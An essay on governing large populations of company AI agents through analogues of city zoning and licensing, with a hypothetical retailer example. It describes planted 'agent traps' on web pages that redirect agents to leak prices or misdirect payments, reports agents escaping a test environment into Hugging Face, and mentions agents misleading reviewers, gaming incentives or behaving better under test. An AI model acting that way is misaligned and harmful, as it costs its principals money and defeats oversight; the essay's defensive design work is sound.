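# City institutions as models for governing millions of AI agents

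## Agent populations and how cities govern strangers

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction along the way. An agent asked to renew a packaging contract may search supplier records, write to six firms, compare their replies and file the new agreement, and the person who assigned the task may look only at the result. Some companies already run thousands of agents, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia expects his company to run millions within ten years. Companies at that scale must keep order among more actors than anyone in charge can know individually, as city governments have long had to do. Cities do this through institutions such as zoning, licensing, policing and public health surveillance. People disagree about whether any of these four would work on software agents inside a company.

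### A company with a million agents

A retailer might use agents for purchasing, coding and customer service, with a separate model for each job. A model is a trained system that many agents can share. Training one is slow and expensive, and the model then stays fixed until someone trains it further or replaces it. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, memory and permissions. On a busy afternoon the retailer might run 700,000 instances of its customer service model, 200,000 of its coding model and 100,000 of its purchasing model. Those million instances are its agent population, which means all the instances an organization runs at once, whether or not they work together.

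Two instances of the purchasing model are the same system, but they can have quite different powers. One has orders to buy cardboard, a spending limit of a few thousand dollars and access to a list of suppliers. Another negotiates freight rates and can open the archive of past contracts. The retailer can shut down the cardboard agent without affecting the model, and an engineer can start another instance with the same instructions almost immediately. But if the retailer replaces the model, all 100,000 purchasing agents change at once.

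Every agent also has a principal, the person or organization that it acts for and that answers for it. The retailer is ultimately the principal for all million agents, though it will usually want a named employee in that role as well, such as the buyer who set the cardboard agent to work. The customer who writes to a service agent about a broken kettle is not that agent's principal, even while the agent is helping. If the agent promises a refund the customer was not due, the retailer has to deal with the consequences.

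### How many agents companies run

The retailer is imaginary, but its size comes from a forecast that people in the industry take seriously. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at a press session during the company's GTC conference in March 2026 that in ten years Nvidia would "hopefully" have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents. Angelo (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future* that Nvidia then had 42,000 employees. The forecast amounts to a hundred agents per employee, and the total number of agents is close to the population of Hong Kong. Huang did not expect employees to have less to do. In Computer Weekly's *Nvidia workforce to be dominated by AI agents in a decade* (2026), he explains that a team once took a month to work from a product specification, which left the person who wrote it free for other things. Once the month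 shrinks to 30 minutes, that person is "on a critical path all the time".

Huang was telling reporters what he hopes will happen, and he sells the chips that agents run on. He also used the conference to launch a toolkit for building agents. His number is still useful for planning, because he would have to govern the resulting agents.

No organization has published evidence that it runs a million agents at once. The published counts for single organizations reach the tens of thousands. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the clearest count because it states what is being counted. The problem, which had been open for about 90 years, was whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, and let agents send messages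 within their own group. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that all of the agents ran on a single advanced model that the public cannot use. During the work, OpenAI trained the model further and moved its agents to the new version. It also used a separate tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. Reading them at ten seconds each, forty hours a week, would take a person more than three and a half years.

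That population had one purpose and lasted less than a week, so it resembles an expedition more than a town. Longer-lived populations are harder to count. Angelo cites McKinsey's chief executive, Bob Sternfels, as saying that the consulting firm has about 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 employees. It is unclear from the article whether Sternfels meant agents running at the same time or agents that someone at the firm had built and might run. McKinsey is also ahead of most organizations. In its own survey of November 2025, 62% of organizations were at least experimenting with agents, but nearly two-thirds had not begun to scale up their use of AI.

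Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of them. This is by far the largest number in circulation, but it doesn't show how many agents are running. It is a total across all of Microsoft's customers, and it counts entries in a registry, a record of which agents exist, what they may do and who answers for them. An entry may stand for an agent that nobody has started in weeks, or for one with a thousand copies at work. If the imaginary retailer made one entry for each job, its registry would show three agents.

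*Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by Jellyfish Research, counts each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an agent and measures how many sessions each user has active in the same interval. About 84% of users never had more than two active at once. The data cover one tool over 30 days, so they don't capture work spread across several products, but they are a useful corrective to talk of millions of agents.

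Agents can also be counted by the hours they work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. If an employee works forty hours a week, fewer than two instances running day and night would produce that ratio. Huang forecasts a hundred agents per employee working around the clock, which by the same arithmetic would mean 420 agent hours for every human hour.

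Hours are also a poor measure of output. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, set one agent to find a more efficient way of training a small language model, and it ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. For keeping order, the best single figure is probably the number of instances running at once, which is the figure used for the retailer, because it shows how many separate actors could be doing something at a given moment. Outsiders can seldom check it, however. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the fact that the public cannot see inside AI companies. Anthropic proposes to report, among other things, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures. Until such reporting is common, a company could run a larger population of agents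 than any on record without outsiders knowing.

### Order among strangers

In a village of two hundred people, much of government depends on people knowing one another. The shopkeeper knows who pays debts, and the constable has a fair idea who broke the window. Small companies depend on the same kind of knowledge, and an engineer with five agents can get it by reading what each one did yesterday.

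Reading everything that agents produce soon becomes impractical. Wilmers and colleagues found that when Anthropic had six agent hours for every human hour, this reading would take even non-technical employees half of the working week. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring the pipelines that the work passes through.

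Officials in a city of a million people do not know the residents, thousands of whom arrive or leave every year, and most residents do not know each other. Officials therefore rely on substitutes for personal knowledge. A restaurant inspector does not need to have met the cook, because the inspector can check the certificate on the wall and compare the kitchen with a written standard. Families, employers, neighbours and custom still keep most people in order most of the time. Officials use the substitutes when these informal controls fail, or when two people have no connection except being on the same street.

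Some people who work with agents have begun to think along these lines. In *The Agent Society*, Steshenko predicts that an AI company's organization chart will come to look like a government's. The census is a directory of every agent and what it does. Lawmakers decide what an agent may touch and under whose identity it acts, investigators trace activity from one agent to the next to find patterns that don't appear in any single log, and courts decide what to do about the findings. A finance ministry works out which agents are worth their running costs, a task that becomes necessary as a company goes from five agents to five hundred. Steshenko has done nearly all of these jobs, but alone and at one company, which limits the essay as evidence. It shows that the vocabulary of government fits the work, but not whether the institutions would perform as they do in a city, which depends on how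 each of them operates.

### What the four institutions do

A zoning code divides a city's land into districts and limits how owners may use the land and how large they may build in each one. New York adopted the first citywide code in the United States in 1916. Under a typical code, nobody may open a tannery in a residential district, however careful the tanner, and the planning office can refuse the permit before construction starts. Zoning can therefore prevent harm without the city having to judge anyone's character. The equivalent for agents would be a bounded part of a computing environment with its own rules on which agents may enter and what they may do there.

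Before a taxi driver picks up a first passenger, the city checks the driver's record, may set a test, and issues a licence number that passengers can see. Cities license businesses such as bars and street stalls in much the same way, while states and national governments usually license doctors and lawyers. The main check happens before any harm and is based on evidence that the applicant is fit for the work. The city can also withdraw the licence later, which gives licensed drivers a reason to keep behaving well. Licensing relies on a register that matches each number to one identifiable holder.

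Police deal mainly with acts. When somebody reports a theft, officers try to establish who did it, and then prosecutors and courts take over. A successful case ends in a sanction such as a fine or a prison term. Because the law applies to everybody in every district, licensed or not, policing covers conduct that no planner or licensing board anticipated. Police usually act after the harm is done. Patrols can interrupt a crime in progress, and the prospect of punishment is supposed to discourage the next one, but deterrence only works on people who can foresee the penalty and want to avoid it.

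Public health surveillance is the routine collection of data on a population to detect and contain harm early. Doctors and laboratories report every case of certain diseases, such as measles, to the health department, whose staff compare the numbers with what is normal for the season. Some departments test sewage, which can reveal an infection in a neighbourhood before many residents have seen a doctor. Surveillance covers the whole population, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. Officials can recall a food or offer vaccines across a district without knowing who fell ill first. Surveillance acts later than licensing but earlier than policing, because it generally needs some early cases to work from and aims to prevent many more. Public health is easily confused with the treatment of individual patients. Steshenko's "public health", for example, is largely an on-call crew that revives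 agents when they hang or fail, which is closer to a hospital. The investigators in Steshenko's essay, who look for patterns across many agents, come nearer to what a health department does.

### The rival positions

People who would adapt these institutions for agents disagree with two other camps. One thinks companies should manage their agents as they already manage their staff or software. The other would give agents constitutions, markets and norms designed for them from the start.

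Much of the disagreement comes from three differences between the retailer's million agents and a million townspeople. The retailer can copy an agent, turning one cardboard buyer into ten thousand by evening. Its agents are nearly alike, and the 700,000 in customer service share a single model. They also act so fast that an agent can take a long series of actions before the employee responsible for it has finished reading the first alert.

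## The case for zoning, and a city designer's objection to it

Zoning saves a planner from having to judge each tanner, and it could likewise save the retailer's engineers from having to judge each agent. Such judgements would soon be out of date, because an agent that behaved well all morning may be misled by a hostile web page in the afternoon. The engineers can instead arrange the network so that no customer service agent can reach the payment system. This restriction applies to agents started later, agents that have misread their instructions and agents that an outsider has tricked, without anyone having to tell them apart.

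Zoning also works without constant human supervision. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that guardrails for agents have to be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and a person often cannot step in.

Cities already govern some machines by where they operate. In *Make Room for Robots* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026), Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews advise officials to start by asking which rules already apply to the space a robot occupies. Los Angeles has speed limits and weight caps for delivery robots. Princeton, Texas, sets hours of operation for drone delivery hubs. The town has little control over drones in flight, which the Federal Aviation Administration oversees, so it regulates the sites they take off from. The retailer is in much the same position if it rents its models from an AI company.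 It did not train the models and has limited ability to see how they work, but it owns the systems they work in.

### Three kinds of code

Most zoning codes separate land by use. The retailer could put customer records, supplier contracts and payments in separate zones and list which jobs may enter each one. Such rules are easy to check, since an agent either has access or doesn't, but they are crude. A purchasing agent choosing stronger boxes has a good reason to look up how many kettles arrived broken, but a strict separation of uses would forbid it.

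Other codes limit measured effects, an approach planners call performance zoning. A workshop may open almost anywhere if the noise, smoke and vibration at the edge of its lot stay below set limits. The retailer's version might let any agent work in the customer zone as long as it reads fewer than 200 records an hour and sends fewer than 50 emails outside the company. The purchasing agent could then look into the broken kettles. The engineers would have to choose sensible limits, though, and measure the total as well as each agent's share, because ten thousand agents could each stay within the limit by reading 199 records an hour and together read almost two million.

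San Francisco had a problem of this sort in December 2025, when a power cut darkened its traffic lights. Moe and Andrews write that Waymo's driverless cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, and sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, who could not keep up. The cars stopped nearly 1,600 times and blocked intersections across the city, even though the rules for a single car had worked as written.

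A third kind of code regulates form. Planners set the height of a building, its distance from the street and where its entrances go, and mostly let the owner decide what happens inside. For the retailer, a form rule would set how an agent connects to everything around it. Every order would go out in the same set of fields, every change to a record would come with a way to undo it, and every agent would have a stop control that staff can reach. An agent that meets those conditions could take on work that nobody foresaw when the engineers wrote the rules.

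Real zoning codes combine all three approaches, and the retailer's probably would too. Separation by use suits payments, since few agents need access to them. Limits on effects suit shared databases, and form rules suit the places where agents interact.

### Zones and conduits

Engineers who protect factories and power grids from hackers have zoned their computers for years. Their main standard is the IEC 62443 series. Part 3-2 (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2020) sets out the procedure, which the retailer could follow almost line by line.

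The retailer first defines the system under consideration, which might include its agents, the databases and tools they use and the links to suppliers, but not the tills in its shops. Next it divides that system into zones and conduits. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a zone as a grouping of assets based on risk, and a conduit as the channel through which two zones communicate. The payment system and the list of approved bank accounts would share a zone, because an intruder who controlled either could steal money. The tools that agents use to read suppliers' websites would go in another zone.

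The retailer then assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and gives each a target security level. The levels run from 1, which guards against accidental misuse, to 4, which guards against skilled attackers with large resources. The payment zone might get a 3 and the web zone a 1. The conduit between them needs a high level because it joins the least trusted part of the system to the most valuable. A companion document, part 3-3, lists the technical requirements for each level, so engineers can compare the protection they have with the protection they want. The retailer documents all this, and the last requirement in ISA's workflow is approval by the asset owner, so the organization that bears the risk has to accept whatever risk remains.

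The standard was designed for industrial equipment, which is more predictable than an agent. A pump controller sends a few kinds of message in a fixed format, so a filter on the conduit can block everything else. Agents write to each other in ordinary language. A filter can check that a message from the contract zone is going to a permitted address, but it will have trouble detecting whether a paragraph about delivery dates also reveals last year's prices.

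### How open a zone should be

Tomašev and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, approach the same problem from economics. They study the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other. They define its permeability as how much events inside and outside the sandbox can influence each other. If the sandbox is fully permeable, the agents simply take part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues regard a completely sealed sandbox as useless, since its value depends on doing something for people.

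They also distinguish sandboxes designed on purpose from those that emerge by accident. They expect accidental, highly permeable sandboxes by default, and compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse in which trading algorithms reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene. No single actor controls permeability across a whole economy, so lowering it requires many parties to agree. Lowering it is easier within a company. The retailer owns both sides of most of its boundaries and can close a conduit on its own authority, except where its agents deal with suppliers' agents.

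One of their tools for lowering permeability is a separate currency. If the retailer's agents bid against each other for computing time in internal credits, a runaway bidding war would use up credits but not money, provided that staff control the exchange between the two. Another is to specify every channel. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, would have agents fetch outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing freely, and have people check code, payments and messages before they take effect in the world. Inside the sandbox, they would divide the market into smaller ones with barriers between them. An agent that runs code could call an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

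They acknowledge the weakness of this design, which they call the leakage problem. Every channel that makes the agents useful is also a way for harm to get out. Human reviewers may not prevent this, because a capable system could mislead them or send more than they can read. The proposals are untested at scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends pilots on contained tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, but has no results from any.

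### A task that crosses three zones

Suppose the retailer's cardboard agent has to renew a packaging contract. It needs last year's prices from the contract archive, new quotes from suppliers' websites and a deposit from the payment system. It has a legitimate reason to visit each of these three zones, and the danger is in what it carries between them. A person who walks past a tannery leaves most of the smell behind, but an agent that has read the archive still has those prices in its working memory when it opens a supplier's website. The website may contain what Tomašev and colleagues call "agent traps", instructions that somebody planted for visiting agents. A trap could lead the cardboard agent to send last year's prices to a bidder, or to pay the deposit into the wrong account, without breaking any zone's entry rule.

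A safer design keeps each agent in its own zone and passes messages between them. An agent in the contract zone writes a request that contains only box sizes and quantities. An agent in the web zone collects quotes and returns a supplier number, a price and a delivery date for each, in fixed fields. The contract agent compares the quotes with last year's prices, picks one and sends the supplier number and a sum to an agent in the payment zone. That agent looks up the account on an approved list and, above a certain sum, waits for the buyer to confirm. A trap on a supplier's page can still corrupt a quote, but it can no longer reach the archive, because the web agent has no access to it. The fixed fields also leave little room for a trap to send instructions back to the contract agent.

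The retailer now runs three agents instead of one, and the work takes longer. Some information also gets lost. A supplier may offer a discount to customers who return their pallets, but the conduit has no field for pallets, so the offer never gets through. Engineers can add that field, and then another for the next good idea, but each new field lets more through the conduit.

All of this assumes that the boundaries hold, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

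Even with sound boundaries, the retailer would soon need exceptions. When a zoning code causes unusual hardship on one piece of land, a city can grant a variance, which lets the owner depart from the rule on that lot. If the retailer's main box supplier burned down, the buyer might want the cardboard agent to approach firms not on the approved list. A well-made variance would name the agent and the task, record who granted it and expire within days. If it had no expiry date, people would later be afraid to remove it because nobody would remember what depended on it.

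Agents that predate the zones cause a different difficulty. When planners make a district residential, cities usually let an existing workshop stay as a "nonconforming use", on condition that it does not expand. The retailer might have an old agent that prepares the monthly accounts and reads the payment database directly, which the new zones forbid. If the engineers cut it off, the accounts stop. They could instead let it continue but forbid anyone to start more copies, the closest equivalent to expanding the workshop. They would also want to set a date for retiring it and put someone in charge of that. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, from an industrial security alliance, divides this job for factory equipment between the owner, who approves the request to decommission, and a maintenance provider, who purges the sensitive data and removes the system.

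### What zoning has done in cities

There have been no trials on large agent populations, so the measured evidence has to come from land use. Separating homes from polluting plants has a real but quite local benefit. In *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values* (2015), Currie, Davis and colleagues studied some 1,600 openings and closings of industrial plants that emit toxic pollutants, in five large American states. They compared houses within half a mile of a plant with houses one to two miles away, before and after the change, and found that an opening cut the value of the nearer houses by about 11%. The pollutants affected air quality only within about a mile, and within that mile a working plant raised the incidence of low birth weight by roughly 3%. These figures measure the benefit of keeping homes away from such plants, but they don't show that a zoning code is the best way to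 do it, since a city could also tax the pollution or make the plant clean it up.

The costs come from codes that restrict much more than nuisances. *Why Is Manhattan So Expensive?* (Glaeser, Gyourko and Saks, 2005) compared the price of apartments with the cost of adding another floor to a new building. If builders could add floors freely, competition should bring prices close to that cost. Prices were more than twice the cost, and the paper attributed the gap to restrictions on land use. This is an inference, since anything else that slows construction could also contribute to the gap.

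Auckland offers something closer to an experiment. In 2016 the city relaxed its code on about three-quarters of its residential land. *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) compares building permits there and elsewhere in the city, before and after the change, and allows for the possibility that builders had just moved from one area to the other. It estimates that the change led to about 22,000 extra permitted homes in five years, or roughly 4% of the city's housing. The old code had evidently prevented a good deal of building that had nothing to do with industrial nuisances such as tanneries.

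For the retailer, the evidence favours a few strong boundaries around the things that can do serious harm, and counts against zoning everything else. A mile of separation does so much good in a city because fumes thin out with distance, but a conduit can directly connect computers on different continents, so engineers have to draw zones by connection. A company also has no house prices to show that it has too many zones. The signs would probably be agents waiting at gateways, and employees copying the contract archive into a looser zone so that they can get on with their work.

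### Washburn's objection

Alexandros Washburn, a former chief urban designer of New York City, thinks AI companies are repeating a mistake his own profession made. His argument in *Chatting with Barbarians: Can Cities Civilize AI?*, published in September 2026, begins with two versions of New York's zoning code.

Common Edge's *An Urban Designer Wants to Civilize AI the Way Cities Create Citizens* recounts that the 1916 code let a building rise straight up to a height set by the width of the street. Above that height, it had to step back along a sloping plane so that light could reach the pavement. A tower covering no more than a quarter of its lot could be any height. Architects responded with the stepped "wedding cake" skyline and the Chrysler Building. Washburn calls a code like this a scaffold for choice, because designers had to exercise judgement within it.

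The 1961 code assigned each lot a floor area ratio, the total floor space a building may have divided by the area of its lot. With a ratio of 10, a lot of 10,000 square feet can hold 100,000 square feet of floor. The code also sorted businesses into use groups so fine that they separated men's hat shops from women's. Washburn blames the ratio for the loss of the old Pennsylvania Station, a low building on an enormous site. The station used far less floor space than the ratio allowed, and a railroad short of money could not ignore the difference. In Washburn's view, the formula had settled the matter two years before the 1963 protests that most people remember. He sums this up as "collapse is not choice", meaning that people are hardly deciding anything when they take an option that the rules have made far more profitable than the rest.

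He sees the same pattern in AI companies that respond to each failure with more rules, tests and refusals. Common Edge calls this "FAR zoning for cognition". On this view, a long rulebook narrows what an agent can do without giving it judgment, and the agent then takes the easiest path left open, even if it leads out of its sandbox.

Washburn's warning is more convincing than the history offered for it. The 1916 code also had use districts, which divided the city into residential, business and unrestricted areas. It set no height limit on slender towers, so the owner could have built something much taller than the station long before 1961. In the mid-1950s the railroad sold a developer an option on the space above its tracks, under a plan that involved demolishing the station. A floor area ratio also leaves an architect some freedom, since 100,000 square feet can be ten storeys over the whole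 lot or twenty over half of it. The use groups support Washburn's warning better. A company that wrote separate rules for agents that buy cardboard boxes and agents that buy paper bags would repeat the problem of the hat shops.

His objection also doesn't apply to every kind of zoning. The code he admires is a zoning code, and he likes it for its rules of form. He would presumably object less to a retailer that required every order to be reversible than to one that listed every permitted order.

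### Forming citizens instead

Washburn's alternative starts from how a city changes the people who move there. In Unfrozen's podcast interview *Chatting with Barbarians*, he says that living in a city forms people because they repeatedly have to make choices, such as which street to take or which door to open. They live with the results and slowly become better at choosing. He borrows the AI researcher Yann LeCun's distinction between slow, deliberate decisions and quick, automatic ones. Deliberation takes a lot of effort, but a person who has worked through enough similar cases no longer has to start from scratch. Someone becomes courageous by acting courageously until it is second nature, and reading rules about courage does not have the same effect.

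If formation worked for agents, its practical advantage would appear where rules no longer constrain them. Washburn asks what happens when the checks and balances are gone and nobody is looking. A zoned agent behaves well because it has no route to the payment system, but a formed agent would leave the money alone even if an engineer misconfigured the gateway and gave it access.

He distinguishes restrictive constraints from "nourishing" ones, and does not want to abolish constraints altogether. A wall across a street removes an option. A river with an island beyond it slows people down and makes them notice that they are crossing into somewhere else, but they can still cross. For the retailer, the wall is a refused connection. The river might be a gateway where an agent has to state why it needs the contract archive, and sees what came of the last such request, before it enters. That design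 is reasonable for the archive, but most companies would prefer to refuse connections to the payment system.

Washburn is testing these ideas in MetaGotham, a simulated part of Manhattan where each agent receives a short "constitution" that defines its role. One agent, instructed to build for the long term, kept trading parcels of land instead, because the simulation made trading profitable and building costly. Washburn concluded that "the environment won" and that people should test the environment in which agents act, since agents can game a test of themselves.

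The story is stronger evidence against written roles than against zoning. If surroundings influence agents more than instructions do, engineers have more reason to govern the surroundings, and zoning is one way to do that. But they would need to consider rewards as well as access. A retailer that scores purchasing agents only on price should expect them to neglect quality, even if it instructs them to consider quality and its conduits are good.

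The result also comes from one agent in one simulation. Common Edge does not report which model ran the agent or how many times the result recurred, and there is no comparison with a city where building was rewarded. Washburn has published no data from MetaGotham. In the interview he describes three planned sets of experiments, which the second half of the book sets out in prose. They are meant to test whether a civic disposition can be measured, whether one agent can pass it to another, and whether an environment can form it. Washburn also runs the startup building the simulation, so he has a stake in the results.

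The theory behind it is more developed. In *Beyond Resilience*, Washburn and Lipizzi (2026) describe a city by its physical structure T, its laws and institutions M, and the practical judgement of its people H. They define civic fitness as T × M × H, so a city with good streets and laws still scores close to zero if its people have no judgement. In their equations, judgement grows in proportion to T × M, declines over time, and rises or falls sharply after a shock depending on how well institutions respond. They propose measuring the result by comparing a composite of city indicators some years after a shock with its average over the three years before. A positive difference means the city is better off than before the shock, which they call civic ascent.

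They offer all this as a structural hypothesis and do not estimate the coefficients. All 133 indicators in the accompanying data map describe New York. Washburn and Lipizzi say that MetaGotham is "currently hosting agents in development", but they leave the method for evaluating agents to a future paper and do not directly claim that the framework applies to agents.

Another simulation offers better evidence on the power of environments, and it weakens Washburn's argument. Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society* describes how the company Emergence AI put five AI models in charge of identical towns, with ten agents in each, for a planned 15 days. The town run by Anthropic's Claude had no crime. The one run by Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. The towns had the same 40 locations and starting conditions, so the differences must have come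 largely from the models or from chance. The platform's paper, *Emergence World* (2026), also prints roles that it gives to agents, so readers can compare conduct with instructions. For example, the "Intel Specialist" is told to gather secrets and trade, expose or weaponize them, so an agent in that role that stirred up trouble would be following its instructions.

### Agents without a past

The most serious reply to Washburn, which he largely accepts, is that people learn from consequences because they remember them, while most agents lose whatever they learned on the last job unless somebody saved it. What companies sell as memory is often a search through stored notes, which Washburn likens to a filing cabinet arranged by an intern who didn't understand the system. He lists seven characteristics an agent would need before an environment could form it, and concedes that today's agents "aren't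 necessarily formable". MetaGotham therefore attaches a form of memory to each agent.

There is a little evidence that lasting memory can make agents different from one another. *Alignment as a Group Property* reports a pilot with three agents that all used the same model. When they kept their memories, their wording grew further apart over time, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between time and divergence. In a run of the same length without memory, the correlation was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from chance. But wording is very different from judgement, and the pilot gives no reason to think that the differences were improvements.

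The retailer could give its longest-serving agents this kind of memory and see whether their decisions improve. It would have to protect the stored notes, because an agent that learns from experience can also learn from misleading content planted on a supplier's website and keep acting on it in later work. Most of its million agents would gain little. A customer service agent that exists only for the eleven minutes it takes to replace a kettle has too little time to learn from experience as a citizen does, but the engineers can still block its access to the payment system.

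## The case for licensing and registering agents

The retailer can block the many agents that never need to handle money from the payment zone, but a few need access to pay the cardboard supplier. A zoning rule that admits purchasing agents doesn't help the retailer decide whether a particular purchasing agent is good enough to admit. Cities use licences to make that decision about individual taxi drivers.

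### Four separate checks

People who call for licensing agents may mean registration, certification, licensing or inspection, and a restaurant shows how these differ. An owner registers the restaurant by filing its name and address with the city, which then knows that it exists and who is responsible for it, but nothing about the food. A cook earns a certificate by passing a food safety exam, but where the exam is voluntary, uncertified cooks can still work. The owner's permit to serve meals is a licence, because serving them without it is an offence. Some months later, an inspector visits unannounced to check whether the kitchen still meets the standard.

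Registering an agent would establish that it exists and that someone answers for it. Certification would show that it passed a test. Licensing would require it to have permission before doing a certain kind of work, and inspection would involve checking it again later. Each can exist without the others. An entry in Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, does not show that an agent does its job well.

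### Who answers for an agent

Most proposals begin with registration. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (October 2024), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asked whom a customer could sue if an agent sold faulty goods or stole a deposit. Workers have to show ID, and a new business has to file an address and the name of someone who can be sued, but an agent could do business anywhere without meeting such requirements. Hadfield wanted a register of agents that trade online, a duty on anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, and possibly a named person or business legally responsible for each one. The article doesn't propose testing the agents or specify who would run the register and what would get an agent removed from it.

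Hadfield saw that finding the owner might not be enough. Courts usually hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and someone who told an agent to make a million dollars may not have foreseen the fraud it committed. The law could make owners liable anyway, or it could let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation, and require the agent to hold assets to pay damages.

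Hadfield then co-wrote a more technical plan, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which describes three tools. Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Certification attaches claims to an instance of an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance, and it can carry the certificates and the link to the owner. If an agent splits a harmful job among helpers it created, the ID can connect them to it. The user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor could issue a certificate. The paper doesn't choose between them, and it leaves the grounds for revoking a certificate as a research question.

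In August 2026 a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators produced a fuller design, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal and issues an identifier that does not reveal the principal's name. When the retailer's cardboard-buying agent contacts a supplier, the supplier can then decide how much to check. It might ignore identity if the agent only wants a price list, and just confirm that the identifier exists for a small order. Before a large order it could ask for the agent's profile, which records the model, evaluations of the model or agent, the principal, the scope of the agent's authority and who approved it. If the agent caused harm, the registry would disclose the principal through a proper legal process.

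The design needs no new law, but the checks are optional, and the agents that people most need to trace are the least likely to register. It will work only if enough businesses turn unregistered agents away. This is much easier inside a company, which owns the gateways and can set them to refuse any agent without an entry. The proposal is also not a full licensing system. The profile lists evaluations, but no particular result is required to register, and Hadfield and colleagues name no offence that would remove an agent from the registry.

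Sinead Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* proposes something closer to a true licence, but only for some agents. Agents that fill in forms or debug code would not need one, but those that spend money, sign contracts or move assets would have to get one from a body that Bovell calls BISA, after the card network Visa. BISA would confirm that the owner is a legal person and make the licence traceable to that owner. An airline selling the agent a ticket would have to check that the licence was valid. BISA could revoke a licence for fraud and would shut down an agent that hackers had taken over. A company with 100,000 agents would tie only some of them to a corporate licence, such as those that handle large sums or negotiate with outsiders.

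Despite its name, this scheme checks the owner, not the agent, so an honest, verified adult could license an agent that confuses a discount with a surcharge. Bovell offers it as a rough framework, and its most useful part is the distinction between agents that need a licence and those that don't.

### What a test can show

These proposals cover identity in much more detail than competence, probably because competence is harder to establish. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate should contain only claims that someone can feasibly check. An auditor can confirm which tools an agent can use, but would struggle to put a useful upper limit on the chance that it will ever break a safety rule.

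A certifier may also skip checks it could have made. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals to websites, often without verifying their privacy policies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with something to hide had more reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had skipped its promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times.

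### A licence for the cardboard agent

Suppose the retailer decides to license the cardboard agent. It only registers its customer service agents, which cannot access the payment system. The licence covers one configuration, which is one version of the purchasing model with one set of instructions and one list of tools. It is harder to say whether the licence can also cover ten thousand copies of that configuration. The registry records the configuration, the buyer responsible for the agent, its test results and the manager who approved the agent.

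The licence first has to define the agent's powers. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) gives a sensible series of increasing powers, from viewing data to preparing a document, drawing up a payment and acting within a financial limit. The cardboard agent might compare quotes from anyone, draw up orders with approved suppliers, and place orders of up to $3,000 by itself. It would not be allowed to approve new suppliers, sign anything that lasts more than a year or hand its authority to another agent. The licence also needs a weekly limit, perhaps $20,000, because an agent with only a limit per order could split a $9,000 purchase into three orders.

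Examiners then test the agent on several hundred past purchases and compare its choices with those of good buyers. They also send it to web pages containing agent traps, like those a dishonest supplier might plant. If it resists all 300 traps, the retailer can be 95% confident that it would fall for no more than about 1 in 100 traps of that kind. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials without a failure.) At $3,000 an order, an agent that failed 1 time in 100 would lose an average of $30 for each trap it met. To bring that down to $3, the retailer could set 3,000 traps and require a perfect score, or cut the spending limit to $300. Copies of the agent could finish a 3,000-trap test overnight, though few people could sit an exam that long.

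The arithmetic holds only for traps like those in the exam, and fraudsters will invent others. An agent may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. The retailer should therefore change the questions often and hide them from the engineers who build the agent. It could also start with a two-week trial in which the agent draws up real orders and the buyer decides whether to place them.

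The licence lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the job ends. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, gives the example of a mortgage-finding task that expires once the customer has the mortgage. A fixed end date also helps because an agent that keeps notes from one job to the next gradually changes after its exam, even if no engineer modifies it.

Deliberate changes should trigger a new exam immediately. The registry can store the model's version number and a digital fingerprint of the instructions and tool list, and the gateway to the payment zone can block any agent that doesn't match. A new model requires the whole exam, because it could change anything the agent does. An edit to the instructions might require only the traps and a sample of the purchases. A new tool needs testing in combination with the old ones, since web search is much riskier for an agent that can also open the contract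 archive. The retailer would have to keep the old model running until the new one passed. If it rents the model, it also needs a contract that bars the provider from changing the model without notice.

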